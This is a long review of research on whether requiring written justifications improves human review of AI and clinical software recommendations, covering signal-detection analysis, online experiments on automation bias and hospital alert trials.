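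Her ability to tell right from wrong is called sensitivity, or d'. It is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong and correct proposals arouse, measured in standard deviations. The usual formula assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false override rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 2% becomes −2.05. The three rules give:

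- Ordinary review: −0.25 − (−2.05) = 1.8
- Reasons for every decision: 0.25 − (−2.05) = 2.3
- Reasons only for overrides: −0.52 − (−2.33) ≈ 1.8

In this example, caseworkers get better at telling wrong suspensions from correct ones when they write reasons for every decision. When they write reasons only for overrides, that ability stays the same, but they need stronger evidence before they object. Their threshold for objecting rises from 2.05 to 2.33 standard deviations above the average suspicion that a correct proposal arouses.

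Tetlock and Mellers make the same point with three equally skilled analysts who judge whether countries are developing nuclear weapons. One raises the alarm on weak evidence, another waits for strong evidence, and the third treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Their error rates differ despite their equal skill. Unless accountability improves how analysts process information or what information they use, "all it can do is change the relative mix of errors".

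A better mix can still be worth having. But at a sensitivity of 1.8, even the best threshold would leave about 44 errors in the example, so caseworkers can't get down to 39 just by becoming more or less willing to object.

### Unequal harms

Adding up the errors treats a tenant who wrongly loses her benefit as no worse off than a city that wrongly keeps paying €640 a month. Suppose instead that approving a wrong suspension does *w* times as much harm as overriding a correct one. The total harm is then:

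- Ordinary review: 30*w* + 19
- Reasons for every decision: 20*w* + 19
- Reasons only for overrides: 35*w* + 9.5

In this example, requiring reasons for every decision always beats ordinary review, because it catches more wrong suspensions at the same false override rate. Requiring them only for overrides beats ordinary review as long as *w* is below 1.9. If a wrongful suspension is three times as harmful as a wrongful payment (*w* = 3), requiring reasons only for overrides has the worst total of the three, 114.5, although it had appeared to reduce errors. The total is 109 for ordinary review and 79 with reasons for every decision.

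It becomes the best of the three if *w* is below about 0.63. This could happen at a bank whose software proposes holding suspicious transfers. Approving a wrong hold may delay a customer's payment by a day, while overriding a correct one may let a thief take €184,000, so the bank may want its analysts to hesitate before overriding. None of these totals includes the work of writing reasons, which is greatest when every decision needs them.

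### What a study must measure

To separate caseworkers' ability to spot mistakes from their willingness to override, a study needs to measure both the hit rate and the false override rate. Suppose a new form raises the hit rate from 40% to 60% only because caseworkers have become more suspicious of all suspensions. With sensitivity still at 1.8, their false override rate would rise from 2% to about 6%. They would override 58 correct suspensions, and total errors would rise from 49 to 78. The form would still look successful if the study reported only the share of mistakes caught.

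Counting how often people agree with the software is even less informative. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how people use AI advice, therefore excluded studies that measured only agreement, accuracy or changes of mind. It included 22 studies that measured whether people accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice. Twenty of those used novices, who may lack the knowledge an experienced caseworker uses to notice mistakes.

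A study should also assign reviewers to the different rules at random. Otherwise, if careful caseworkers volunteer for the new form, their skill will look like an effect of the form. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat planned random assignment for accountability and algorithmic advice in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* Researchers should check the final decision too, since a caseworker can rightly reject a suspension but replace it with another wrong decision.

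Recording how confident reviewers are that each recommendation is wrong would also help. Mistakes may vary more than correct recommendations do, since some may be obvious and others undetectable. If so, the simple formula can show a change in sensitivity when only reviewers' threshold for overriding has changed. With confidence ratings, researchers can calculate hit and false override rates at several thresholds and see whether reviewers have improved at all of them.

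Errors are rare, so such a study has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 40% to 30%, researchers would need roughly 350 wrong recommendations under each rule. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, that means about 7,000 cases per rule, and more if caseworkers differ a lot from one another. Researchers can add extra errors to reduce the number of cases needed, but caseworkers who see errors more often may become more suspicious, which would shift the threshold being measured.

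## Experiments on people reviewing AI recommendations

Experimenters can plant as many errors in the AI recommendations as they need, but none of the experiments described here required some reviewers to write out their reasons and then compared both their accuracy and their speed with those of reviewers who did not have to. Each tests only one part of such a requirement, such as the extra work or the expectation of having to explain a choice.

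### Extra work for each correction

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, paid 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". Participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves, so they controlled the mistakes. Some figures came from the wrong year or emissions category, some had a wrong digit, and some broke one of the rules printed at the bottom of the screen.

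Each participant checked ten tables. About half had to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, while the others only had to click. In the first three tables, the AI was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. The researchers also offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, in which the AI was wrong four times.

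People who had to type the correct value objected less often than people who only had to click. They missed more of the AI's errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to click. This difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for characteristics such as age, attitudes to AI and time spent on the task.

In signal detection terms, the extra typing seems mainly to have raised people's threshold for objecting. Total accuracy doesn't show this. With four wrong figures and three correct ones, if the hit rate fell by 3 percentage points, the false override rate would have to fall by almost 9 points for accuracy to rise by 2.

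This result is most relevant to rules that require reasons only for overrides, like the one for SweetREX. Writing a paragraph takes longer than finding and typing one number, so requiring written reasons might deter people more. Beck and colleagues leave open whether loan officers would behave the same way if they had to supply extra documentation to reject an AI's recommendation.

The researchers suggest dividing the work, with one group judging whether the AI is right and another correcting the cases the first group flags. In a benefits office, one caseworker could mark a suspension as doubtful and a colleague could find out whose wages it was based on. The first caseworker could then object without doing extra work, but the office would need two people for each doubtful case. Asking for reasons whether caseworkers accept or object would also even out the work. The experiment can't show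 whether that helps, because participants could accept a figure without typing anything.

Neither of the other changes made a clear difference. Participants who started with three wrong answers did about as well on the later tables as those who started with three right ones. Someone who doesn't notice the early errors has no reason to become suspicious. The bonus did not improve accuracy, perhaps because it was small and only one person in ten could win it, or because people were already doing their best.

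Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI. Those with more negative views missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Their advantage may depend on the task, since suspicion helps when the AI is wrong in four cases out of seven. If only one proposed suspension in 20 is wrong, equally suspicious caseworkers could stop many correct ones.

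Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of those that broke a rule. In one table the AI was right, but seeing why required knowing two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Requiring reviewers to give reasons is unlikely to help if they don't understand the rule they are applying.

People spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables. After controlling for other characteristics, the researchers found that slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. They did not compare the times of people who had to type and people who didn't, so the experiment does not measure how much time the extra step added.

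### Expecting to explain a choice

Older research gave some reason to expect that responsibility would make people more careful. *Check the box!* (2023) describes flight simulations by Skitka and colleagues (2000) in which people whom the experimenters made responsible for their performance checked the automation more and made better decisions. In another of their simulations from that year, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, which is relevant to the AI Act's rule that two people must verify a biometric match.

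*Check the box!* reports an experiment on hiring. The 93 participants, nine in ten of them full-time students, had to choose the best five of ten job applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant. They did this for two jobs, with at most ten minutes for each. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

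A control group of 28 people received basic instructions. A second group of 32 also read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. The second group reported feeling more responsible, but they did not check more or choose better. On average, they picked 4.16 of the five right applicants in the first task and 4.19 in the second, compared with 4.10 and 4.46 in the control group. They spent 207 seconds on the applicants' main pages in the first task and 269 in the second, compared with 234 and 285 in the control group. None of these differences was statistically significant.

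The result is weak evidence against the idea that just telling people they will have to give reasons makes them more careful. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about half an applicant out of five. The control group already chose more than four of the five right applicants, which left little room for improvement. According to the paper, people in experiments also expect researchers to evaluate them anyway, so the control group may have felt accountable too.

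The instructions also didn't name anyone who would read the answers, so participants lacked the respected audience that Tetlock thinks accountability needs. In the end nobody had to justify anything because the researchers dropped that step.

A third group read a warning that similar systems make errors. In the first task, they opened about 15 pages of detailed information, compared with eight in the control group, but did not choose significantly better applicants. An auditor counting page views would have rated them the more careful reviewers. Across all participants, those who opened more of these pages did choose better (the correlation was 0.49 in the first task), perhaps because diligent people both open more pages and choose better.

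Busuioc and Alon-Barkat planned to test whether accountability reduces a narrower error, the tendency to adopt an algorithm's advice more readily when it matches one's stereotypes. They had found this tendency in an earlier survey experiment in the Netherlands. The abstract of the new study gives no results. The question matters because a review step could improve average accuracy and still miss the errors that fall on a disadvantaged group.

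### Deciding before seeing the advice

A reviewer could record her own conclusion before the software shows its recommendation, instead of explaining herself afterwards. Researchers count this among "cognitive forcing" measures, which push people to think analytically about advice. One of Colorado's August proposals would have given employers a reason to have reviewers record their conclusions first. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) cites Buçinca and colleagues (2021) for cognitive forcing measures, and mentions an experiment in which delaying the advice made people less likely to give too much weight to what they saw first. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) calls cognitive forcing a promising way to stop people relying too much or too little on AI.

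In some newer experiments, people decide before they see the AI's recommendation, mainly so that researchers can see who changes their mind. Haduong and Smith had 302 online workers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, then showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise their answers. Because every participant decided first, the experiment can't show whether doing so helped.

Johnson had people diagnose an invented disease in 40 images on their own, then diagnose the same images again with advice from an AI. When participants had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, the median participant repeated the right answer only 33% to 42% of the time, depending on the stakes. Having already reached the right answer was therefore weak protection against wrong advice. But participants did not see their earlier answers, and people in pilot tests had not noticed that the images were the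 same. A benefits office could make a disagreement much harder to overlook by displaying the caseworker's first note beside the software's proposal.

Reviewers can also be misled when an AI agrees with them. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate in front of them. The experts followed the AI more closely when its estimate resembled their own earlier mistake, an effect the researchers call false confirmation. The researchers also cite a study of doctors who used an AI when assessing the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of the doctors changed a wrong assessment that the AI had confirmed, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

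A caseworker who decides first by looking at the payroll entry can make the same mistake as software that relies on that entry. If both attribute the wages to someone else with the same surname, her note will make the suspension look more certain. Deciding first should help more if she has to consult something the software didn't use, such as the payslip. Deciding first also commits her to a position, and in the 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people's thoughts became simpler once they had taken one.

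Rosbach and colleagues put half the images in each round under a time limit. The experts relied more on the AI under the limit, although false confirmation seemed to weaken. Because all the experts made a first estimate, this experiment doesn't measure the benefit of deciding first either. The case for deciding first rests on the older research and on the value of a dated note as evidence in court.

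### Higher stakes and longer deliberation

A reviewer who has to sign her reasons may feel that more depends on the decision. Johnson tested whether higher stakes make people use AI advice better. The 52 online workers who remained after exclusions looked at pictures of creatures made of blocks and diagnosed the disease if they saw at least two symptoms. The AI was wrong about 12 of the 40 images.

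In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild, and participants expected to lose some of a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, the bonus was £4.50 and the threshold was 90%. With AI support, the high-stakes group took just under half a standard deviation longer over each diagnosis (d = 0.44). They were not significantly more accurate and followed wrong advice more often (r = 0.27, a small to medium effect).

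In the low-stakes group, people who had been right alone were more likely to resist wrong advice when they spent longer on an image. Their odds of resisting roughly tripled with each standard deviation of extra time (an odds ratio of 3.09). In the high-stakes group, that ratio is multiplied by 0.32, which gives about 1, so extra time was associated with neither more nor less resistance. The high-stakes group deferred more overall, but the estimates don't support the abstract's description of participants increasingly deferring to wrong advice as they took longer.

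It is also unclear how much the two groups differed in what they felt was at stake. Participants' median rating of the diagnoses' importance was five out of five in both groups. The larger bonus may have made people anxious about money without making them care more about the diagnosis. Johnson suggests that people who found the images hard to judge may have deferred to the AI under pressure, possibly to share responsibility for the result.

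Haduong and Smith paid participants $0.50 for each correct answer in a task where half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. In one condition, participants also lost $0.80 for each wrong answer, but they took about 30 seconds per review with or without this penalty. With the penalty, participants who received no explanation of the AI's verdict became worse at keeping a right answer against wrong advice, by 6% on average. Among those who read an explanation written by ChatGPT, the drop was 8%.

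In another condition, participants had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus. They took about 20 seconds, and their accuracy fell slightly. Those given ChatGPT explanations became significantly worse both at accepting correct advice and at rejecting wrong advice. The clock on the screen evidently made people rush even when they had time to spare. Showing caseworkers how long they have spent on a file could have the same effect.

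Neither experiment suggests that pressure alone improves review. Requiring written reasons might still improve it, because the reasons can direct the caseworker's extra effort to a specific question, such as whether the date of birth matches. A caseworker who only signs under a warning about serious consequences isn't directed to check anything in particular.

### Reasons written by the machine

A machine-written rationale could give the reviewer something specific to check, or it could lead her to accept the recommendation without thinking. To find out which happens, a study has to measure accuracy separately from agreement with the AI. For example, if the AI is wrong in 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases, two reviewers could each agree with it 90 times but differ in accuracy. A reviewer who overrides ten wrong recommendations gets 90 cases right, while one who overrides ten correct recommendations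 gets 70 right.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, studied 228 people screening real proposals for a global health competition. Of the screeners, 72 were experts, meaning they had ties to the organiser, MIT Solve, as employees, sponsors or reviewers. The screeners decided which of 48 proposals met the minimum standard for the next round. They made some decisions unaided. For others, GPT-4 recommended passing or failing the proposal, with or without a written rationale.

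Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal when they had the AI's recommendation. Adding a rationale made no significant difference when the recommendation rested on objective criteria, but on subjective criteria screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave one. Experts and non-experts reacted alike.

The computer also recorded mouse movements. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more on its recommendation were more likely to override it, particularly if it came with a rationale. They may have noticed weak arguments by reading closely, or they may have already disagreed and clicked to find support for their view.

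These results don't show whether the decisions were better. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the experiment, reports on the quality of 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners who received AI recommendations, with or without rationales, did better than those who had no AI support. Adding rationales made screeners more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve their decisions. There was also some evidence that rationales led screeners to reject more proposals that were unconventional but had high potential.

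Early proposals have no certain right answers, so the AI's error rate depends on whose verdicts are used as the benchmark. The comparison with unaided screening may also be less settled than it appears in the abstract. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the software company Okoone, describes how the research compared screeners' decisions with those of four human experts. In that account, recommendations alone brought screeners closer to the experts, but adding a rationale removed the improvement. A company blog is weak evidence, but both it and the researchers' abstract report that the rationales did not add quality.

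*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used questions with known answers. The 320 online participants predicted either whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student passed a course. For each of their 20 predictions, they saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's answer, which was wrong in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. Some participants received no explanation of the answer, while others read one that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

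Participants followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Persuasive explanations had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant, and extreme persuasion seemed to put some people off. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. An analysis not planned in advance suggested that this was because explanations led people to follow more of the AI's wrong answers, an increase at least as large as the one for right answers.

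In another unplanned analysis, the extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. The recorded times understate how much time explanations add in general, because timing started only once the full text was on the screen. The researchers had the text appear word by word, at an average speed of about six seconds per 100 words. Few people read that fast, so the recorded times probably include some of the reading but not all of it.

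Haduong and Smith obtained a conflicting result. Participants who read ChatGPT's explanations were significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's verdict or the review with the influential words highlighted. Half the verdicts were wrong, so anyone who always agreed would have scored 50%. More agreement alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, and the explanations probably helped people tell correct verdicts from wrong ones.

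The difference may be due to the tasks. Unaided, people are right only about 55% of the time when judging whether a hotel review is fake, so they can learn from an explanation that points out suspicious phrases. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, participants already had the relevant facts in a short table. ChatGPT also wrote its explanations to fit whichever verdict the AI had given, and its arguments for wrong verdicts may have been less convincing.

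A rationale for suspending someone's benefits may help the caseworker judge the proposal if it points her to a discrepancy between two documents that she would not have compared. If it only restates "undeclared wages of €1,900" in three fluent sentences, she learns nothing and may become more confident. Offices could reasonably ask for rationales of the first kind, with a reference to each document, and test them on old files that include known mistakes before relying on them.

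### From volunteers to officials

The experiments differ from office work most obviously in how often the AI was wrong.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Wrong AI answers | Change tested | Effect on decisions | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | 4 of 7 | Typing the right value after objecting | Fewer errors caught, fewer false overrides | Not compared |
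| *Check the box!* | 93 people, mostly students | 3 of 10 | Responsibility and expected questions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Haduong and Smith | 302 online workers | 12 of 24 | A 30-second limit | Slightly lower accuracy | 20 seconds instead of 30 |
| Johnson | 52 online workers | 12 of 40 | Higher stakes | More wrong advice followed | Longer (d = 0.44) |
| Marusich and colleagues | 320 online workers | About a quarter to a third | Machine-written rationales | More agreement, no significant change in accuracy | Longer with extreme persuasion |

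Frequent errors keep reviewers alert, so the volunteers in these experiments may have caught a larger share of errors than caseworkers would in an office where errors are rare. This could be true even though caseworkers know their own rules better than the volunteers knew emissions accounting.

Expertise doesn't seem to remove the problem. Rationales influenced MIT Solve's experts as much as the other screeners, and pathologists were susceptible to false confirmation in a task they perform routinely. Experts should be better at catching errors that require knowledge of the rules, which the volunteers checking emissions figures mostly missed. But when a decision calls for judgment, a fluent argument for the AI's answer may persuade experts too.

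The experiments with bonuses and penalties give little support to the idea that officials will be more careful than volunteers because they have more at stake. Officials also know who will read their reasons and what that person usually accepts, and none of these experiments reproduced that.

Participants also had no time to form habits. Beck and colleagues note that their task may have been too short to show the full effect of the extra typing, because a small burden can feel heavier as the work goes on. In an office, the burden could instead shrink if staff learn a few stock phrases that make objecting almost as easy as agreeing.

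People object less when objecting takes more work, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to real offices. Beck and colleagues note that survey researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern, with respondents learning to answer "no" when a "yes" brings follow-up questions. A caseworker with 30 files left on a Friday afternoon has a stronger reason to save effort than someone paid £1.95 to check ten tables. The size of the effect in an office is unknown.

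## Hospital and clinic trials of mandatory justification

Doctors with a full waiting room also have good reason to save effort, and hospital software has prompted them for written justifications for years. When a doctor orders a drug on screen, the software can check the order against the patient's record and interrupt her for a justification before the order takes effect. Researchers can turn this step on in some clinics and leave it off in others, and no other field offers trials that so closely resemble a justification step in an office.

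### The antibiotic prompt

Viruses cause most coughs and colds, so antibiotics rarely help, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, suspected that many of these doctors already know the guidelines and that more teaching would therefore change little. They designed a trial of three other remedies. One of them, "accountable justification", works as follows:

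1. A doctor orders an antibiotic and enters a diagnosis for which guidelines advise against one, such as a common cold, acute bronchitis or influenza.
2. An alert summarises the guideline for that diagnosis, for example that antibiotics are not indicated for non-specific upper respiratory infections.
3. If she still wants to prescribe, the alert asks her to tick a box and type her reason in an empty text field. It offers no ready-made reasons.
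4. The alert warns her that her reason will appear in the patient's record, where colleagues can see it. If she leaves the field blank, the record will state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".
5. If she cancels the order, she doesn't have to write anything, and no statement appears in the record.

The alert stays silent for patients with certain other illnesses, because the guidelines may not apply to them.

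This prompt lets a prescription through even if the doctor leaves the justification field empty, so a doctor in a hurry can always treat her patient, but her colleagues can see that she gave no reason. The approval gates that engineers propose for AI agents would reject an empty field.

Persell and colleagues expected the prompt to remind doctors what the profession recommends, expose their choices to their peers, and make prescribing more work than not prescribing. Only the first two effects give a doctor anything to think about. A doctor who cancels the order to avoid typing has made the recommended choice without examining the case further, and counting prescriptions doesn't distinguish her from one who reconsidered.

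### The pilot and the main trial

The first test found no effect. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) reports a pilot with 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic. A randomly chosen half got the justification prompt for a year. The researchers also randomly assigned two other interventions, a list of alternative treatments and a monthly email comparing each clinician with the lowest prescribers, so a clinician could get none, some or all of the three.

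In the year before the pilot, these clinicians prescribed antibiotics at 24.7% of the visits where guidelines advised against them, compared with 5.2% during the pilot. But the rate fell about as far without the prompt (to 5.9%) as with it (to 4.7%). After adjustment for the other remedies and for earlier prescribing, the odds ratio was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.29), so the prompt could have more than halved the odds of an inappropriate prescription or more than doubled them.

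Even the four clinicians who received none of the interventions prescribed less. Like everyone in the pilot, they had taken a short course on the guidelines, received up to $300 a month for taking part and knew that researchers were counting their prescriptions. The prescribing rate fell much less among ten colleagues who stayed out of the study, from 35.3% to 28.6%. The researchers think being observed may have reduced prescribing so much that the prompt had little room to reduce it further.

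The main trial was much larger. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) followed 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles for 18 months. The researchers randomised whole practices so that colleagues in the same building worked under the same rules. The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics at visits where guidelines advised against them. A practice could receive more than one intervention, and the last column adjusts for this and for earlier trends.

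| Remedy | At the start | After 18 months | Fall beyond that in control practices, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |

Justification therefore prevented about seven inappropriate prescriptions per 100 such visits. The raw fall of 18 points greatly overstates its effect, because control practices improved by 11 points without it.

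The Hospitalist's *Even modest reductions are important* (2016) excerpts an editorial on the trial by the paediatrician Jeffrey Gerber. He points out that control clinicians knew someone was monitoring them and may have prescribed less as a result, which would hide part of the prompt's effect. That is plausible, but the estimate could also be too high for ordinary clinics, because the clinicians had volunteered and volunteers may respond better to a prompt than those who refuse to be studied.

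A doctor could avoid the prompt by recording sinusitis, which sometimes justifies an antibiotic, instead of bronchitis. Persell and colleagues looked for such a shift in diagnoses in the pilot and found none.

They also checked whether clinicians had withheld antibiotics that patients needed, which matters here as much as false overrides do in the review of AI recommendations. Eight patients who came back within 30 days with a bacterial infection might have benefited from an antibiotic at the first visit. None died or had a prolonged hospital stay, and the eight were spread evenly across the groups. Eight cases are too few to rule out a small increase in harm.

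### After the prompts ended

Some of the improvement was lost after the trial ended. Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017) reports that inappropriate prescribing had risen compared with control practices 12 months after the researchers stopped the interventions. Fierce Healthcare reports that comparison with peers had the longest-lasting effect, perhaps because those clinicians had come to see themselves as careful prescribers.

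A conference report in The Hospitalist sounds more optimistic, calling the results durable, based on 3,192 visits to 224 clinicians after the trial. Both accounts could be true, since prescribing can rise back towards the control level and still stay below where it started. The follow-up offers little evidence that an office could keep the benefit if it dropped the requirement for written reasons after a year and a half.

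The rebound also suggests that the prompt worked mostly by making prescribing a nuisance or by embarrassing doctors in front of their colleagues. If typing reasons had changed how doctors thought about bronchitis, the effect would probably have lasted after the text box was gone. But the guideline summary disappeared along with the text box, so the rebound may have happened because doctors no longer saw that reminder.

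### Later prompts for blood pressure and statins

In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a prompt that is closer to reviewing an automated recommendation. At 15 clinics, software looked for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. When a doctor in the intervention group opened such a patient's chart, an alert recommended a specific drug or a change of dose, with the order already ticked. To continue, the doctor had to accept the recommendation, postpone it, or override it and choose a reason from a list. As with SweetREX, doctors had to give a reason only if they disagreed.

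Doctors overrode 742 of the 1,243 alerts, or 60%. They postponed another 15% by clicking "remind me next visit", which didn't require a reason, and sometimes postponed the same alert at several visits in a row. Samal and colleagues note that doctors may have done this to avoid giving a justification. Busy doctors may also have wanted the delay, because the alert appeared before they had spoken to the patient. One doctor used the comment field to ask for the removal of an alert "THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT".

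Even so, the alert seems to have changed care. Patients in the intervention group received a recommended treatment 49.9% of the time, compared with 34.6% under usual care, and their blood pressure improved more. Many doctors evidently dismissed the alert and later ordered the treatment through the normal menus, so counting only overrides would have made the alert look like a failure.

In four cases, doctors appear to have ordered a drug by mistake because the order was already ticked, and the patient noticed the error. One patient found losartan, a blood pressure drug, on her visit summary and wrote that she had never taken it. Her doctor replied that there may have been a misunderstanding and removed it. A reviewer who has to get past a screen before she can start work may likewise accept whatever the software has already filled in.

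Results were less encouraging for statins, which lower cholesterol. Wang and Groene (2020), in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, review a 2018 trial by Patel and colleagues with 96 primary care doctors. Some doctors were emailed a list of patients eligible for a statin, and had to choose whether to prescribe one and justify the choice. Prescribing rose by 4.1 percentage points more than under usual care, but the confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 13.1, so the list may have had no effect. When the doctors also saw how they compared with their peers, prescribing rose by 5.8 points more than under usual care (0.9 to 13.5). The two estimates are too close and too uncertain to show that the peer comparison had an effect of its own.

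*Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials in children, found that interventions involving accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than the alternatives. Much of that evidence concerns audits and feedback, so it supports holding doctors accountable more than requiring them to justify prescriptions in writing.

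### A stop that was hard to pass

At two academic hospitals in Philadelphia, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues tested an alert much stricter than the antibiotic prompt (*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, 2010). Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause dangerous bleeding when a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to a nearly absolute block on ordering the two drugs together or to the hospitals' standard practice.

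The block changed what clinicians did far more than the antibiotic prompt had. After 57.2% of 194 alerts, they did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of 148 in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin.

There were four delays in 194 alerts, but the patients who waited were not necessarily the ones whom the block protected from a dangerous combination, so the small number of delays does not by itself show that the block was acceptable. If the researchers had not been watching for harm, they could have reported only the large improvement.

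### What clinicians write

Meeker and colleagues evaluated the antibiotic prompt by what doctors prescribed. Other researchers have read what clinicians enter when software prompts them for a reason. The worst results come from two teaching hospitals in Riyadh.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million alerts at those hospitals from June 2015 to December 2017. Physicians overrode 95.2% of them. After each override, they had to pick a reason from a menu, and were then prompted for free text. Four out of five overrides came with no real reason, since physicians picked "no overridden reason selected" in 38% of cases and "physician approved override", which only restates the action, in 43%.

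They typed something in only 13,461 cases, less than half a percent. Of these entries, 9,158 were meaningless characters such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Some of the legible entries were hardly more informative, such as "DR DECISOON".

Two pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides against patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate. The sample included similar numbers of most types of alert, regardless of how common each type was, so 79% is not an estimate for all 4.2 million overrides. The result still shows that physicians can give a bad reason for a good decision. For example, the software could flag a 9 mg dose of warfarin made up from tablets of different strengths as several duplicate drugs, and a physician who had already seen that warning many times would have nothing to explain when overriding it.

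She may treat the next alert the same way, which is dangerous because only 43% of the sampled overrides of new drug allergy alerts were appropriate.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found similar variation across 23 studies. Clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. Reviewers judged at least 63% of drug-allergy overrides appropriate, but the share for drug-interaction overrides ranged from 0% to 95%. Clinicians' most common reasons included "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

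An auditor can look up the second of these reasons because it describes the past, but the first is a promise, so the auditor has to come back later to see whether the doctor kept it. In nearly nine in ten overrides in the blood pressure trial, the doctor made a similar promise to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Samal and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors had read the recommendation and had sound clinical grounds to wait. They may be right, but "will review chart" is also an easy option for a doctor who just wants to dismiss the alert. The hospital could find out by checking how many of the 283 patients whose doctors promised a repeat measurement got one.

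Clinicians do better when the question is simple and has a factual answer. Papanikolla, Bursua and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the accuracy of a mandatory indication field*, studied a US medical centre where prescribers must state which infection an antibiotic is for, either by ticking a common infection or typing another. In 350 randomly sampled prescriptions, 92.5% of the entries matched the doctor's notes. Half of the 16 clearly wrong entries confused urinary with genital infections, so the centre reworded the menu.

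This is evidence that prescribers fill in such a field honestly, but not that they choose the right treatment. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for a cold and ticks "cold" has filled in the field accurately, even though the treatment is wrong. In an earlier hospital study by Timmons and colleagues, which Papanikolla and colleagues summarise, 74% to 80% of stated indications matched the chart, and 13.6% of the antibiotic orders were inappropriate. Prescribers also chose "other" for 41% of orders, mostly because the true reason was missing from the list.

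Brown, Guzman and colleagues (2025), in *Clinicians’ Reasons for Non-Visit-Based, No-Infectious-Diagnosis-Documented Antibiotic Prescribing*, reviewed 2,298 antibiotic orders that clinicians in a Chicago health system had placed without a visit or a coded infection. They found an explanation in the patient's notes for 92% of the orders. They asked clinicians about 160 orders that had none and received answers about 62. In 19% of the answers the patient was travelling, in another 19% the drug was for the clinician's own relative, and in 18% the clinician had made a diagnosis but not written it down.

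The researchers considered 21 of these 62 prescriptions probably appropriate and 17 inappropriate, with the rest doubtful or impossible to judge. A missing reason can therefore help an auditor decide which prescriptions to review, but it doesn't show that a prescription was inappropriate. Clinicians with worse reasons may also have been less willing to answer. A mandatory field might deter some of them from prescribing, because few doctors would want to enter a reason such as "for my husband" in a record that their colleagues can read.

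### Few prompts or many

| Design | How often it interrupts | What it demands | Basis for the alert | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
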